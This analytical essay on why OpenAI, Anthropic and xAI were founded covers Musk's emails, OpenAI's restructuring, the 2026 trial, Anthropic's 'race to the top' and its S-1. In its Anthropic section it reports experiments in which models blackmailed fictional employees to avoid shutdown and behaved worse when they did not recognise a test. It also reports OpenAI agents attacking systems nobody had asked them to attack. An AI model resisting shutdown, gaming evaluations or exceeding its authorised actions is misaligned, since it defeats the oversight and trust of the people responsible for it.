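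In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman also objected to Altman. They told him that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" According to a passage the commentator Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman later settled the matter with them in a private deal, in which he got the title and promised to resign under certain conditions. This was an odd safeguard, because the lab's founders had already explained why promises to give up power were not enough.

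Musk answered the letter within ten minutes. He told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. By keeping one man from controlling the lab, the founders had put their largest source of money at risk.

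### Tesla, or billions a year

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI, he argued that it was lucky the for-profit plan had failed, since the company could never have raised enough. The founders looked for money elsewhere, and in January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Some of the safety team worried about where that might lead. Musk, who OpenAI says had first agreed to the offering, rejected it because he thought everyone involved would lose their credibility.

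On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, had just shown him figures on conference papers, and Musk asked him what to do. Karpathy replied that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million, excluding computing, and that Google could easily afford it. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, adding that nothing except Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He thought Tesla's chance of being a counterweight was small but not zero.

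Karpathy also wrote that a lab which published its research but could not seriously compete "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. People close to OpenAI rarely considered in the released correspondence that its work might be helping its rival. Karpathy saw this possibility as a reason for OpenAI to get bigger, though it could equally have been a reason to publish less or do a different kind of research.

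Moving the project into Tesla would have turned a lab founded to be an open nonprofit into a secret project inside a public company, to compete with another public company. In September, Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Brockman testified that Musk planned to keep the AGI work at Tesla secret because the shareholders would not like it (*Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far*).

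Musk left the board in February 2018. On 26 December 2018, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis". The name is redacted in the copy on OpenAI's website.

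Nine days earlier, Altman had told him about a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". OpenAI had been renting machines from Google, the company it was meant to counterbalance.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP in March 2019. According to the draft, the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field" had forced OpenAI to grow faster than planned. The lab expected to need many billions of dollars, which it had not been able to raise as a nonprofit. Forming an ordinary for-profit company might have meant giving up the mission, so the founders had designed a "capped-profit" one.

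Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them money. These rules were real attempts to keep the lab different, and they were more detailed than anything in the 2015 emails.

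The limit was loose, since first-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. According to *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Vinod Khosla, who led that round with Reid Hoffman, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so he could earn up to $5 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. An investor with that much to gain has nearly the same reasons to hurry as one with no limit. Khosla also considered Google formidable, but he was more troubled that the Chinese company Baidu was recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters, and he wanted "another AI effort in the West".

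With the draft, Altman mentioned a "multi-billion dollar investment" under discussion. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion, a hundred times what OpenAI would have paid for computing under the 2016 offer. This solved the problem of scale by tying the lab to another of the world's largest technology companies. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, so Musk's 2024 lawsuit overstated the tie when it called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Metz and Ghaffary 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). And someone whose only fear was a Google monopoly could reasonably prefer two giants to one. But the founders had also wanted a lab without "any financial obligations", as Altman put it in 2015, and OpenAI now had large ones.

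The arrangement lasted six years. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replaced it in October 2025 with a more conventional for-profit corporation, and Microsoft received a 27% stake and kept access to the technology through 2032. The nonprofit still controls the corporation and owns a share that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

### Reasons and motives

At the 2026 trial, each side argued that the other had used Google as an excuse. Musk's lawyers relied on Brockman's private journal, where an entry from August or September 2017 (reports differ) called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Newsday (2026), Brockman testified that his stake was now worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. He also testified that his finances still came second to the mission,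 according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

In another entry, from November 2017, Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they had a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called the evidence proof of "knowingly false assurances". OpenAI responded by publishing more of the notes, and argues that Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit, and refused because accepting would have been deceptive. The fuller text partly supports this, since Brockman was plainly trying to avoid telling a lie. But he also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". In September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue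 with the nonprofit, and they had let him believe they were more certain of this than they felt.

The notes also rank what Brockman and Sutskever wanted: a for-profit with suitable controls first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something else third. Because the second option already included funding, the ranking suggests that capital was not their only reason for preferring a for-profit. Personal gain may have been another, and so may recruitment, since Brockman told Musk two months later that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

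Better evidence that money affected their judgement comes from the September letter, which the two men wrote to the other negotiators long before any lawsuit. They admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had driven their decisions. They had thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?", and so they had not pressed Musk on control and had almost failed to make the best argument against an AGI dictatorship.

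Musk's motives were mixed as well. OpenAI recalls that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Yet Brockman, whom Musk was suing, recalled that when Musk left for Tesla "the most important thing" was that Google should have a counterweight. Brockman's testimony deserves some weight because it helps his opponent, and it suggests that Musk's fear of Google was genuine, though he seems to have trusted a counterweight only if he ran it.

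The verdict left the question of motive open, but for the premise that OpenAI would stay different, it matters less which motive was stronger than that both favored the same decisions. Whenever the founders considered raising more money or taking more control, fear of Google and self-interest both gave them a reason to do it, so a sincere founder would have had very little warning that he was going wrong.

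### Could OpenAI have mattered without the money?

OpenAI's defence is that a lab without this capital would have been irrelevant. Altman told Musk in 2022 that "we saw no alternative to a structure change", given the amount of capital they needed. The fundraising figures support this. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to a 2024 statement by OpenAI, for a total of roughly $135 million. Brockman wrote in his journal that the lab needed up to $150 million for 2018 alone. Khosla, an interested party, said that Altman had "no other source" of money. Musk had also demanded billions a year, so his quarrel with the founders was never about whether the lab needed that kind of money.

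Some evidence suggests the shortage was less urgent than this implies. Brockman wrote in the same journal entry that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In September, he and Sutskever had believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, although Altman was confident only of tens of millions. They then tried to raise money for the nonprofit. By January Brockman reported an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments, which probably decided the choice between the two. Donations might have kept a good research laboratory going for years, but they would not have paid for a machine to match Google's.

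Whether OpenAI needed such a machine depends on the leverage premise. Brockman described another kind of leverage in January 2018, when he told Musk that "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", since officials often mistrusted what companies told them. It should also not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Fourteen months later OpenAI had a company of its own to defend, which gave officials a new reason to discount its advice. The capital gave OpenAI influence through capable models, but raising it meant losing some of the influence that came from having nothing to sell.

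OpenAI became a leading lab, which Musk had said it could not do without a dramatic change in resources. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the money increased *q*, the chance that the careful lab would lead. But it did nothing to keep *C*, the danger if that lab led, below *R*, the danger if Google did. OpenAI relied on its charter, its board and the character of its leaders for that. Anthropic's founders, who were on the staff through most of these changes, left to start their own lab.

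## Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. They had told OpenAI that their next project would probably focus less on products and more on research. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six others from OpenAI. Five years later it was a leading seller of AI and had filed to go public. Its founders have defended that path mainly with the leverage premise, that a lab at the frontier can improve the outcome in ways an outsider cannot.

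### Why the founders left

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the split with OpenAI was over how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly. He rejected the common explanations that it was over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its turn towards commerce, pointing out that he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He had concluded that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that people with their own vision should go and carry it out.

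This is one side's account, given four years later by the head of a competitor, and it doesn't specify which of OpenAI's decisions he objected to. But it fits the founders' history, since they did not leave out of opposition to building bigger models. According to Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views, several of them had developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that AI systems improve predictably with more computation and data, and had then led the training of GPT-3. They were confident that powerful AI was coming partly because they had helped work out how to build it.

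In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls entering the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks, and the lack of easy answers left him with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He came to think that the chance of disaster depended on how carefully developers trained and tested their models, and on whether they would hold one back when something looked wrong. Some people had spoken as if that chance were fixed, like the odds in a roll of the dice.

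This gave him the idea for Anthropic. A company that built AI carefully could make other companies' models safer as well as its own, so the overall risk would be lower than if it did not exist. That is the net-effect premise, which OpenAI's founders left out of their emails in 2015. But the premise needs more support than the observation that developers' choices matter, because one could also try to change those choices by regulating developers or by working for them, and Amodei had already tried the second.

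### What the research requires

In the 2023 statement, Anthropic first explained why it expected AI to advance quickly. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and it could keep growing because training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Anthropic expected this computation to grow roughly another thousandfold within five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

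That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not show that AI would arrive as soon without Anthropic. The trend resulted from the combined spending of all the labs, and a new lab would add to that spending.

Anthropic then gave several reasons for working with large models, and they do not all require a lab at the frontier.

Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. For example, a model must be able to plan before it can carry out a plan to deceive its testers. Anthropic wrote that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that research on them might be intractable without such systems. This argument calls for work on the most capable models, though in 2023 nobody had yet built one near human level.

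Some safety methods work only on capable models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers need to be near the frontier when such a method first becomes possible, but perhaps not for long afterwards, because they can keep studying it on the same models after more capable ones exist.

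*Safety methods may work differently as models grow.* To find out, researchers need models of several sizes, with the largest close enough to the frontier to provide evidence about the next frontier model. A lab that trains its own models has these, but an outside group could do the same work if a developer shared them.

*Someone may have to prove that large models are dangerous.* Proving this requires access to a dangerous model, but not ownership of it. Outsiders might even be more convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

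Anthropic also wanted an organisation that knew how to put new safety research into real systems quickly. A company needs a product for that, but the product does not have to be the best on the market.

A further reason, influence over policy and industry norms, appears more clearly in the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and colleagues write there that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over the rest of the field. Such influence requires the attention of rivals and officials, which a company near the front can get more easily, and the leader more easily still.

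The value of Anthropic's work at the frontier depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which the company did not claim to know. It described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but enough careful work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

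The earlier inequality gives a different result in each case. If safety is easy, *R* (the risk when the rival leads) and *C* (the risk when the careful lab leads) are both small, so it matters less who leads. If safety is impossible, *R* and *C* are both high and nearly equal, because care doesn't help when no method works. A careful lab would then do no good by reaching powerful AI first, and the case for its existence would rest on the warning it could give beforehand. A leader's care makes a large difference only in the intermediate case.

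This is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but Anthropic also observed that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. In that case, a company would have to recognise the danger when its models were most valuable and persuade everyone, including its own investors, to stop.

### Could safety researchers do without their own lab?

The main objection to the leverage premise is that researchers could do this work without starting another competitor. They could experiment on smaller models, study models that other companies sell, or take jobs at an existing lab.

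In 2023, Anthropic accepted that safety research might in principle need only smaller models, but believed that large models differ in kind from smaller ones and gain some abilities suddenly. It also argued that buying access to another company's model was not enough. A customer can send the model questions and read its answers, but researchers need much more access to examine its internal workings or change its training. Anthropic concluded that it had to develop large models itself.

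Two experiments that Amodei describes in his January 2026 essay help show how far this answer holds. In one, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. They ran the same test on leading models from the other major developers, which often did the same. Anthropic therefore made an important discovery about its rivals' models without having built them.

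In the other experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, and it then behaved worse. The result matters because it suggests that a model can pass a safety test by recognising the test. The researchers needed access to the inside of the model and couldn't have done this by sending questions to a finished product, but a developer can give that access to people who don't own the model. Some developers also publish models for anyone to download and alter, though these are not usually the most capable.

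Anthropic's recent proposals weaken its claim that outsiders cannot get enough access to frontier models. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. If outsiders can have such access, they can study these models closely without building a rival company.

There are good replies. No lab offered outsiders that kind of access in 2021, and a lab that offers it can usually withdraw it. Evaluators are also there to check a developer's work, which leaves little room for a long research programme the developer might not like. And training models costs far more than a university can afford.

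The option of working inside another lab is harder to dismiss, because the founders had done it. At OpenAI they could study some of the most capable models in the world, but they didn't have the final say over what OpenAI did. An employee who finds a problem can report it, but the people in charge decide whether to delay a release. The need to experiment on large models therefore explains why safety researchers should work at a frontier lab, but not why they should start one. The best reason to start one is control over at least one frontier developer, together with whatever influence that gives over the others.

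Amodei's more recent explanation of his timing creates a further difficulty. In September he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to prevent those dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

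This supports the claim that safety research needs capable models. But it also means that in 2023, when Anthropic gave that claim as a major reason for its existence, researchers could learn little from even the best models about the dangers that worried the company most. Amodei could answer that Anthropic had to build its team and raise money early to be ready when models became worth studying, and that it learned useful methods along the way. That is plausible, but it would mean that if Anthropic sped up the race, it did so from the start, before much of the benefit of its early work arrived.

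### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic answers the worry about speed with what it calls a "race to the top," an effort to get AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei says the aim is to show that a company can be responsible and still succeed, so that market pressure pushes others to follow. He insists that the aim is not to rush to build safe AI before a competitor builds unsafe AI.

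He describes three ways that could happen. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. They may also copy a responsible practice to stop losing employees to the company that started it. And when a company publishes a detailed account of its models' risks, the public and lawmakers can ask its competitors better questions.

Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it happens without anyone coordinating it.

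The mechanism is plausible in a field where companies compete for a small number of people. It also offers more leverage than arguing with management, which Amodei had found so frustrating at OpenAI, because a rival can ignore an argument more easily than the loss of its best researchers. But the account comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and companies can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The account therefore leaves open how far competitors have copied Anthropic.

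The mechanism should also work better for publishing a report on a model's risks, which takes some staff time and may attract recruits, than for holding back the model itself. Holding it back could cost a company billions, and a competitor that refuses to do the same may gain enough customers to make up for the staff it loses.

Amodei gives an example of this problem. Anthropic runs a filter that detects and blocks answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the filter accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Some other companies have similar filters, but he fears that they could remove them to save money, which would put everyone under pressure to do the same. He concludes that no single company can solve the problem voluntarily and that governments may have to act. If a 5% cost can put a safeguard at risk, competition alone is unlikely to lead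 companies to accept a long delay.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top. The leading company can do more to pull the others up, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company further back can still have some effect, so Anthropic could have gone more slowly and accepted less influence. The important question is how much influence it would have lost, and his evidence about recruits doesn't measure that.

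### The bet, and what Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's best-known statement of its reasoning is in its constitution. Askell and colleagues call building a technology they fear "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. The bet is that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

The "if" matters because Anthropic does not present AI's arrival as certain in that passage. Calling the decision a bet is more candid than presenting it as a duty, since one can lose a bet. But the passage gives no odds, and most of the people a loss would hurt had no part in the decision.

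Near the end of the document, Anthropic describes the same choice as a bet that it is better to take part in developing AI than to abstain. It adds that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is therefore defending its decision to take part in a bad situation, without defending the race as a good way to develop AI, and it says that it takes full responsibility for its actions. A critic would reply that Anthropic now contributes considerably to that situation.

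Anthropic's view of its proper place in the race has changed over time, as its statements to different audiences show. Its 2021 incorporation papers, which Willison (2026) quotes, give its public purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", without limiting how advanced the AI may be.

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had reserved an early Claude for safety research in 2022 and began releasing it once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic warned against safety-motivated work that sped up dangerous technology, but it did not want to be so cautious that careful researchers were left with systems "far behind the frontier". A reader could fairly have concluded that Anthropic would stay close to the leaders without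 trying to pull ahead.

Anthropic made a more ambitious case to investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising deck in which Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over the next 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time. According to the deck, the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

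The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. A company can try to build the best model while keeping its research secret to avoid helping competitors. A fundraising deck is also meant to impress. But if Anthropic believed that the leaders would soon be out of reach, staying near the frontier without leading could not have been a long-term plan. The deck also gave investors, and any competitor who read the report, a reason to hurry.

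Whether Anthropic ever promised not to advance the frontier is disputed. The 2023 statement contains a wish and a policy on publishing, but no promise about what the company would train or release. The evidence for a firmer commitment comes from private conversations. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented its best version as stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both recalled that Amodei had led them to believe Anthropic's releases would not advance the public frontier.

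Two separate recollections are fairly good evidence that Amodei described such a policy, at least as an intention, but they aren't evidence of a binding commitment. The company's published position left it free to change course. Still, people who invested in Anthropic or defended it on that understanding had reason to feel misled. A policy that exists only in conversation does little to restrain a race, because rivals cannot rely on it and nobody can hold the company to it.

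By 2026 Anthropic no longer presented itself as following the leaders. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it was "currently winning that AI race" and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei argues that the record supports his strategy, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He may be right about particular decisions. But better models bring in more money for research, and a stronger position gives the company more influence. Each reason for being near the frontier is therefore also some reason for being at the front, and the argument has no natural stopping point short of that.

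### From rival labs to authoritarian states

The rival in Anthropic's argument has also changed. In 2023 the company worried about both competing companies and competing countries, and its reason for existing was that safety-minded people should be among the leading developers. The constitution still compares Anthropic with developers who care less about safety, but authoritarian countries have become more prominent in the company's public arguments about whether to build AI at all. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic declared that democracies had to lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to gain global military dominance.

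In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". Even if all the companies in democratic countries agreed to stop, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue. He therefore called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

He also ranked those who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with advanced AI and then by undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies came fourth, which he found "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of one. China had become the rival in this part of his argument, but competing labs were still the rival when he discussed the danger of losing control of AI. Some of them, he complained, had shown "disturbing negligence" over sexualised images of children, which gave him little confidence that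 they would handle harder problems.

By September China had also become a limit on how careful American companies could be. Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He now wanted the industry to slow down, but only by as much as the American lead over Chinese projects allowed (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). To protect that lead, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

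In November Amodei repeated that a halt was infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He gave two other reasons against a halt, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. He supported both talks with China on AI safety and keeping the controls on chips.

This version strengthens the worse-rival premise in one respect. It is hard to show that one American company is safer than another before either has built anything dangerous, but much easier to show that a government with a record of mass surveillance might use AI for more of it.

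Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A country may have the best model without the factories to turn it into drones. He also warns that China might act against Taiwan, or against American AI projects, if it believed America was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. He is not quite fair when he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI which might escape human control will obey governments once China has it. In the passage he quotes, Amodei writes that the Chinese projects would also run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

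Those last words are harder to defend. In the same essay, Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and says similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If these are the careful developers, the difference between *R* and *C* may be too small to support his argument.

Competition with China is also a weaker justification for Anthropic than it seems. Even if a Chinese lead would be a disaster and American companies have to stay ahead, OpenAI and Google were already ahead in 2021, and by Amodei's own reasoning others would have done Anthropic's work nearly as fast. The threat from China is therefore a reason for America to have frontier labs, but not to add another. To justify Anthropic specifically, Amodei has to return to the original claim that it would be more careful than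 OpenAI or Google, or would make them more careful.

He could reply that the two arguments work together, since America should lead and the most careful American company should be ahead of the others. But someone can fully accept the argument about China and still think Anthropic's entry did more to speed up the American companies than to make them safe.

The inevitability argument also has limits. Amodei believes that losing imported chips and equipment would slow China by a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. So he thinks governments can influence when powerful AI arrives, at least in China. Karpf goes further, arguing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Neither point proves that a general slowdown would work, but both make it more plausible that policy can change when powerful AI arrives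 and that founders did not have to accept the date as fixed.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus an American company files with regulators before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company had to explain why it exists to investors who might care mainly about their money, and it could be sued if it misled them.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section runs to 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*) and about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

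The length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, because companies list every risk they can think of, since investors who have been warned have less reason to sue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the document closely and thought it played down the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understated how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

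The passages about competition matter more to the founding argument. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A month after the filing, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that all companies should hold back together but that none can reasonably do so alone. Mowshowitz reports that the prospectus takes roughly this position on slowing down, in that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but the other measures had to apply across the industry. Amodei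 announced some further voluntary steps in November.

OpenAI's founders in 2015, and Anthropic's after them, had argued that they should build a dangerous technology because less careful people would otherwise build it first. Anthropic was now applying the same argument to a step that Amodei himself considered among the most dangerous, and it had a commercial reason to take it as well as a protective one.

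Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is intended to keep the company to its public purpose. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of shares, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the mission from outside shareholders, who might want faster growth. It offers less protection if the founders come to believe they have to hurry because a rival is close behind.

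## How later labs used or changed the argument

Musk had helped launch OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and by 2023 he thought the world needed a counterweight to OpenAI as well. In a Fox News interview that April, he called Microsoft-backed OpenAI and Google's DeepMind the "two heavyweights in this arena", as the trade news site PYMNTS reported. He admitted he would be starting late but said he would "try to create a third option". According to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk Says He Will Launch Rival to Microsoft-Backed ChatGPT* (2023), he said that his AI, then called TruthGPT, "might be the best path to safety". He again accused Larry Page of not taking safety seriously.

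### xAI and the third option

Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023. Two days later he gave his reasons in an online talk, which Hawley describes in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*. Musk said that AGI was going to happen and that one could be either a spectator or a participant, but "as a spectator, one can't do much to influence the outcome". He said a participant could create an alternative that was "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft. He was asserting the inevitability, worse-rival and leverage premises.

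Musk's "hopefully" is more modest than anything he wrote in 2015, with reason. By his own account, OpenAI, the last careful lab he had helped to found, had become "super closed source and frankly voracious for profit". If he was right, that is evidence for the premise that a rival would be worse, but also against the premise that a new lab will stay different.

Musk gave two reasons why xAI would do better. The first was that xAI, unlike Alphabet and Microsoft, was not publicly traded, so the stock market could not push it in "questionable directions". But OpenAI was not publicly traded either, and Musk thought it had gone wrong.

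The second was a theory of safety. Musk wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, and he expected it to spare people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, since someone would have to choose the morality and someone else might invert it. The theory is weak. Biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them, and a curious AI might be content to keep a small number of people. It also assumes that researchers can give an AI a lasting goal of their choosing, which is much of the difficulty in AI safety.

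Musk was already discussing AI policy with political leaders before he launched xAI. On launch day, he told two members of Congress in a public discussion that he had recently raised AI safety with senior Chinese leaders, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He said his warning that a superintelligence could supplant the Communist Party had seemed to resonate with those leaders. Few people who run AI labs get such a hearing, and Musk got it as the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

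Musk's only argument about the net effect was the general case for rivalry, that "competition makes companies honest". That argument works best when customers can judge what they are buying, and is less reassuring about a danger that neither the company nor its customers can see yet. In March, Musk had also signed an open letter on AI objecting to an "out-of-control race".

### A pause letter and a new company

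*Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) sets Musk's years of warnings about AI beside his launch of xAI. The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on developing anything more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (Reuters) reports that Musk registered xAI that same month. By April he was hiring researchers away from Google.

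In June 2023 Musk told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. In July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

Those two explanations are consistent with each other and with signing the letter, just as a government can propose disarmament and keep arming until the others agree. Musk also saw the facts much as the letter's critics did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America.

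Musk was more hopeful about China and told the members of Congress that he believed Beijing would be open to working on international rules for AI. One of them, Mike Gallagher, doubted that this would slow China down. If Musk was right, one of the most common reasons for thinking a pause impossible was weaker than most people supposed, and he had less excuse for giving up on a pause within four months.

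Musk's third explanation is less satisfactory. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Lopatto and Robertson, who covered the trial live for *The Verge*, report that Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed too. This explains why the letter did not oblige him to stop, but not why he kept quiet about a company that stood to gain from a pause. The letter exempted models up to the level of GPT-4, so a newcomer with no model could have spent the six months catching up.

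Musk's remark in Paris counts against that motive, because he could hardly have planned around a pause he never expected. But whether a pause is realistic depends partly on what people like Musk do, because when a prominent signatory starts a lab, the others have another reason to think nobody intends to stop.

### What became of xAI's differences

By the time of the trial, Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the first of his two safeguards was about to disappear. He had criticized OpenAI for its secrecy, but he testified that xAI had not made its most advanced models open source, though he said it would. When the lawyer asked whether the profit motive threatened safety at xAI too, Musk agreed that it was an issue across the board.

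Musk also testified that xAI was the smallest of the main AI developers and probably would not reach AGI first. In terms of the earlier inequality, he was conceding a low *q*, the chance that the careful lab leads. Most of xAI's benefit would then have to come from *b*, its influence on everyone else. Musk showed some sign of seeking that influence in 2026 when, as Fortune reported, he proposed that rival labs review one another's frontier models before release, with the government as a last resort. A lab owner can offer his own models for such a scheme, which a commentator cannot. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the company was meanwhile still releasing new models under the name SpaceXAI, including Grok 4.5.

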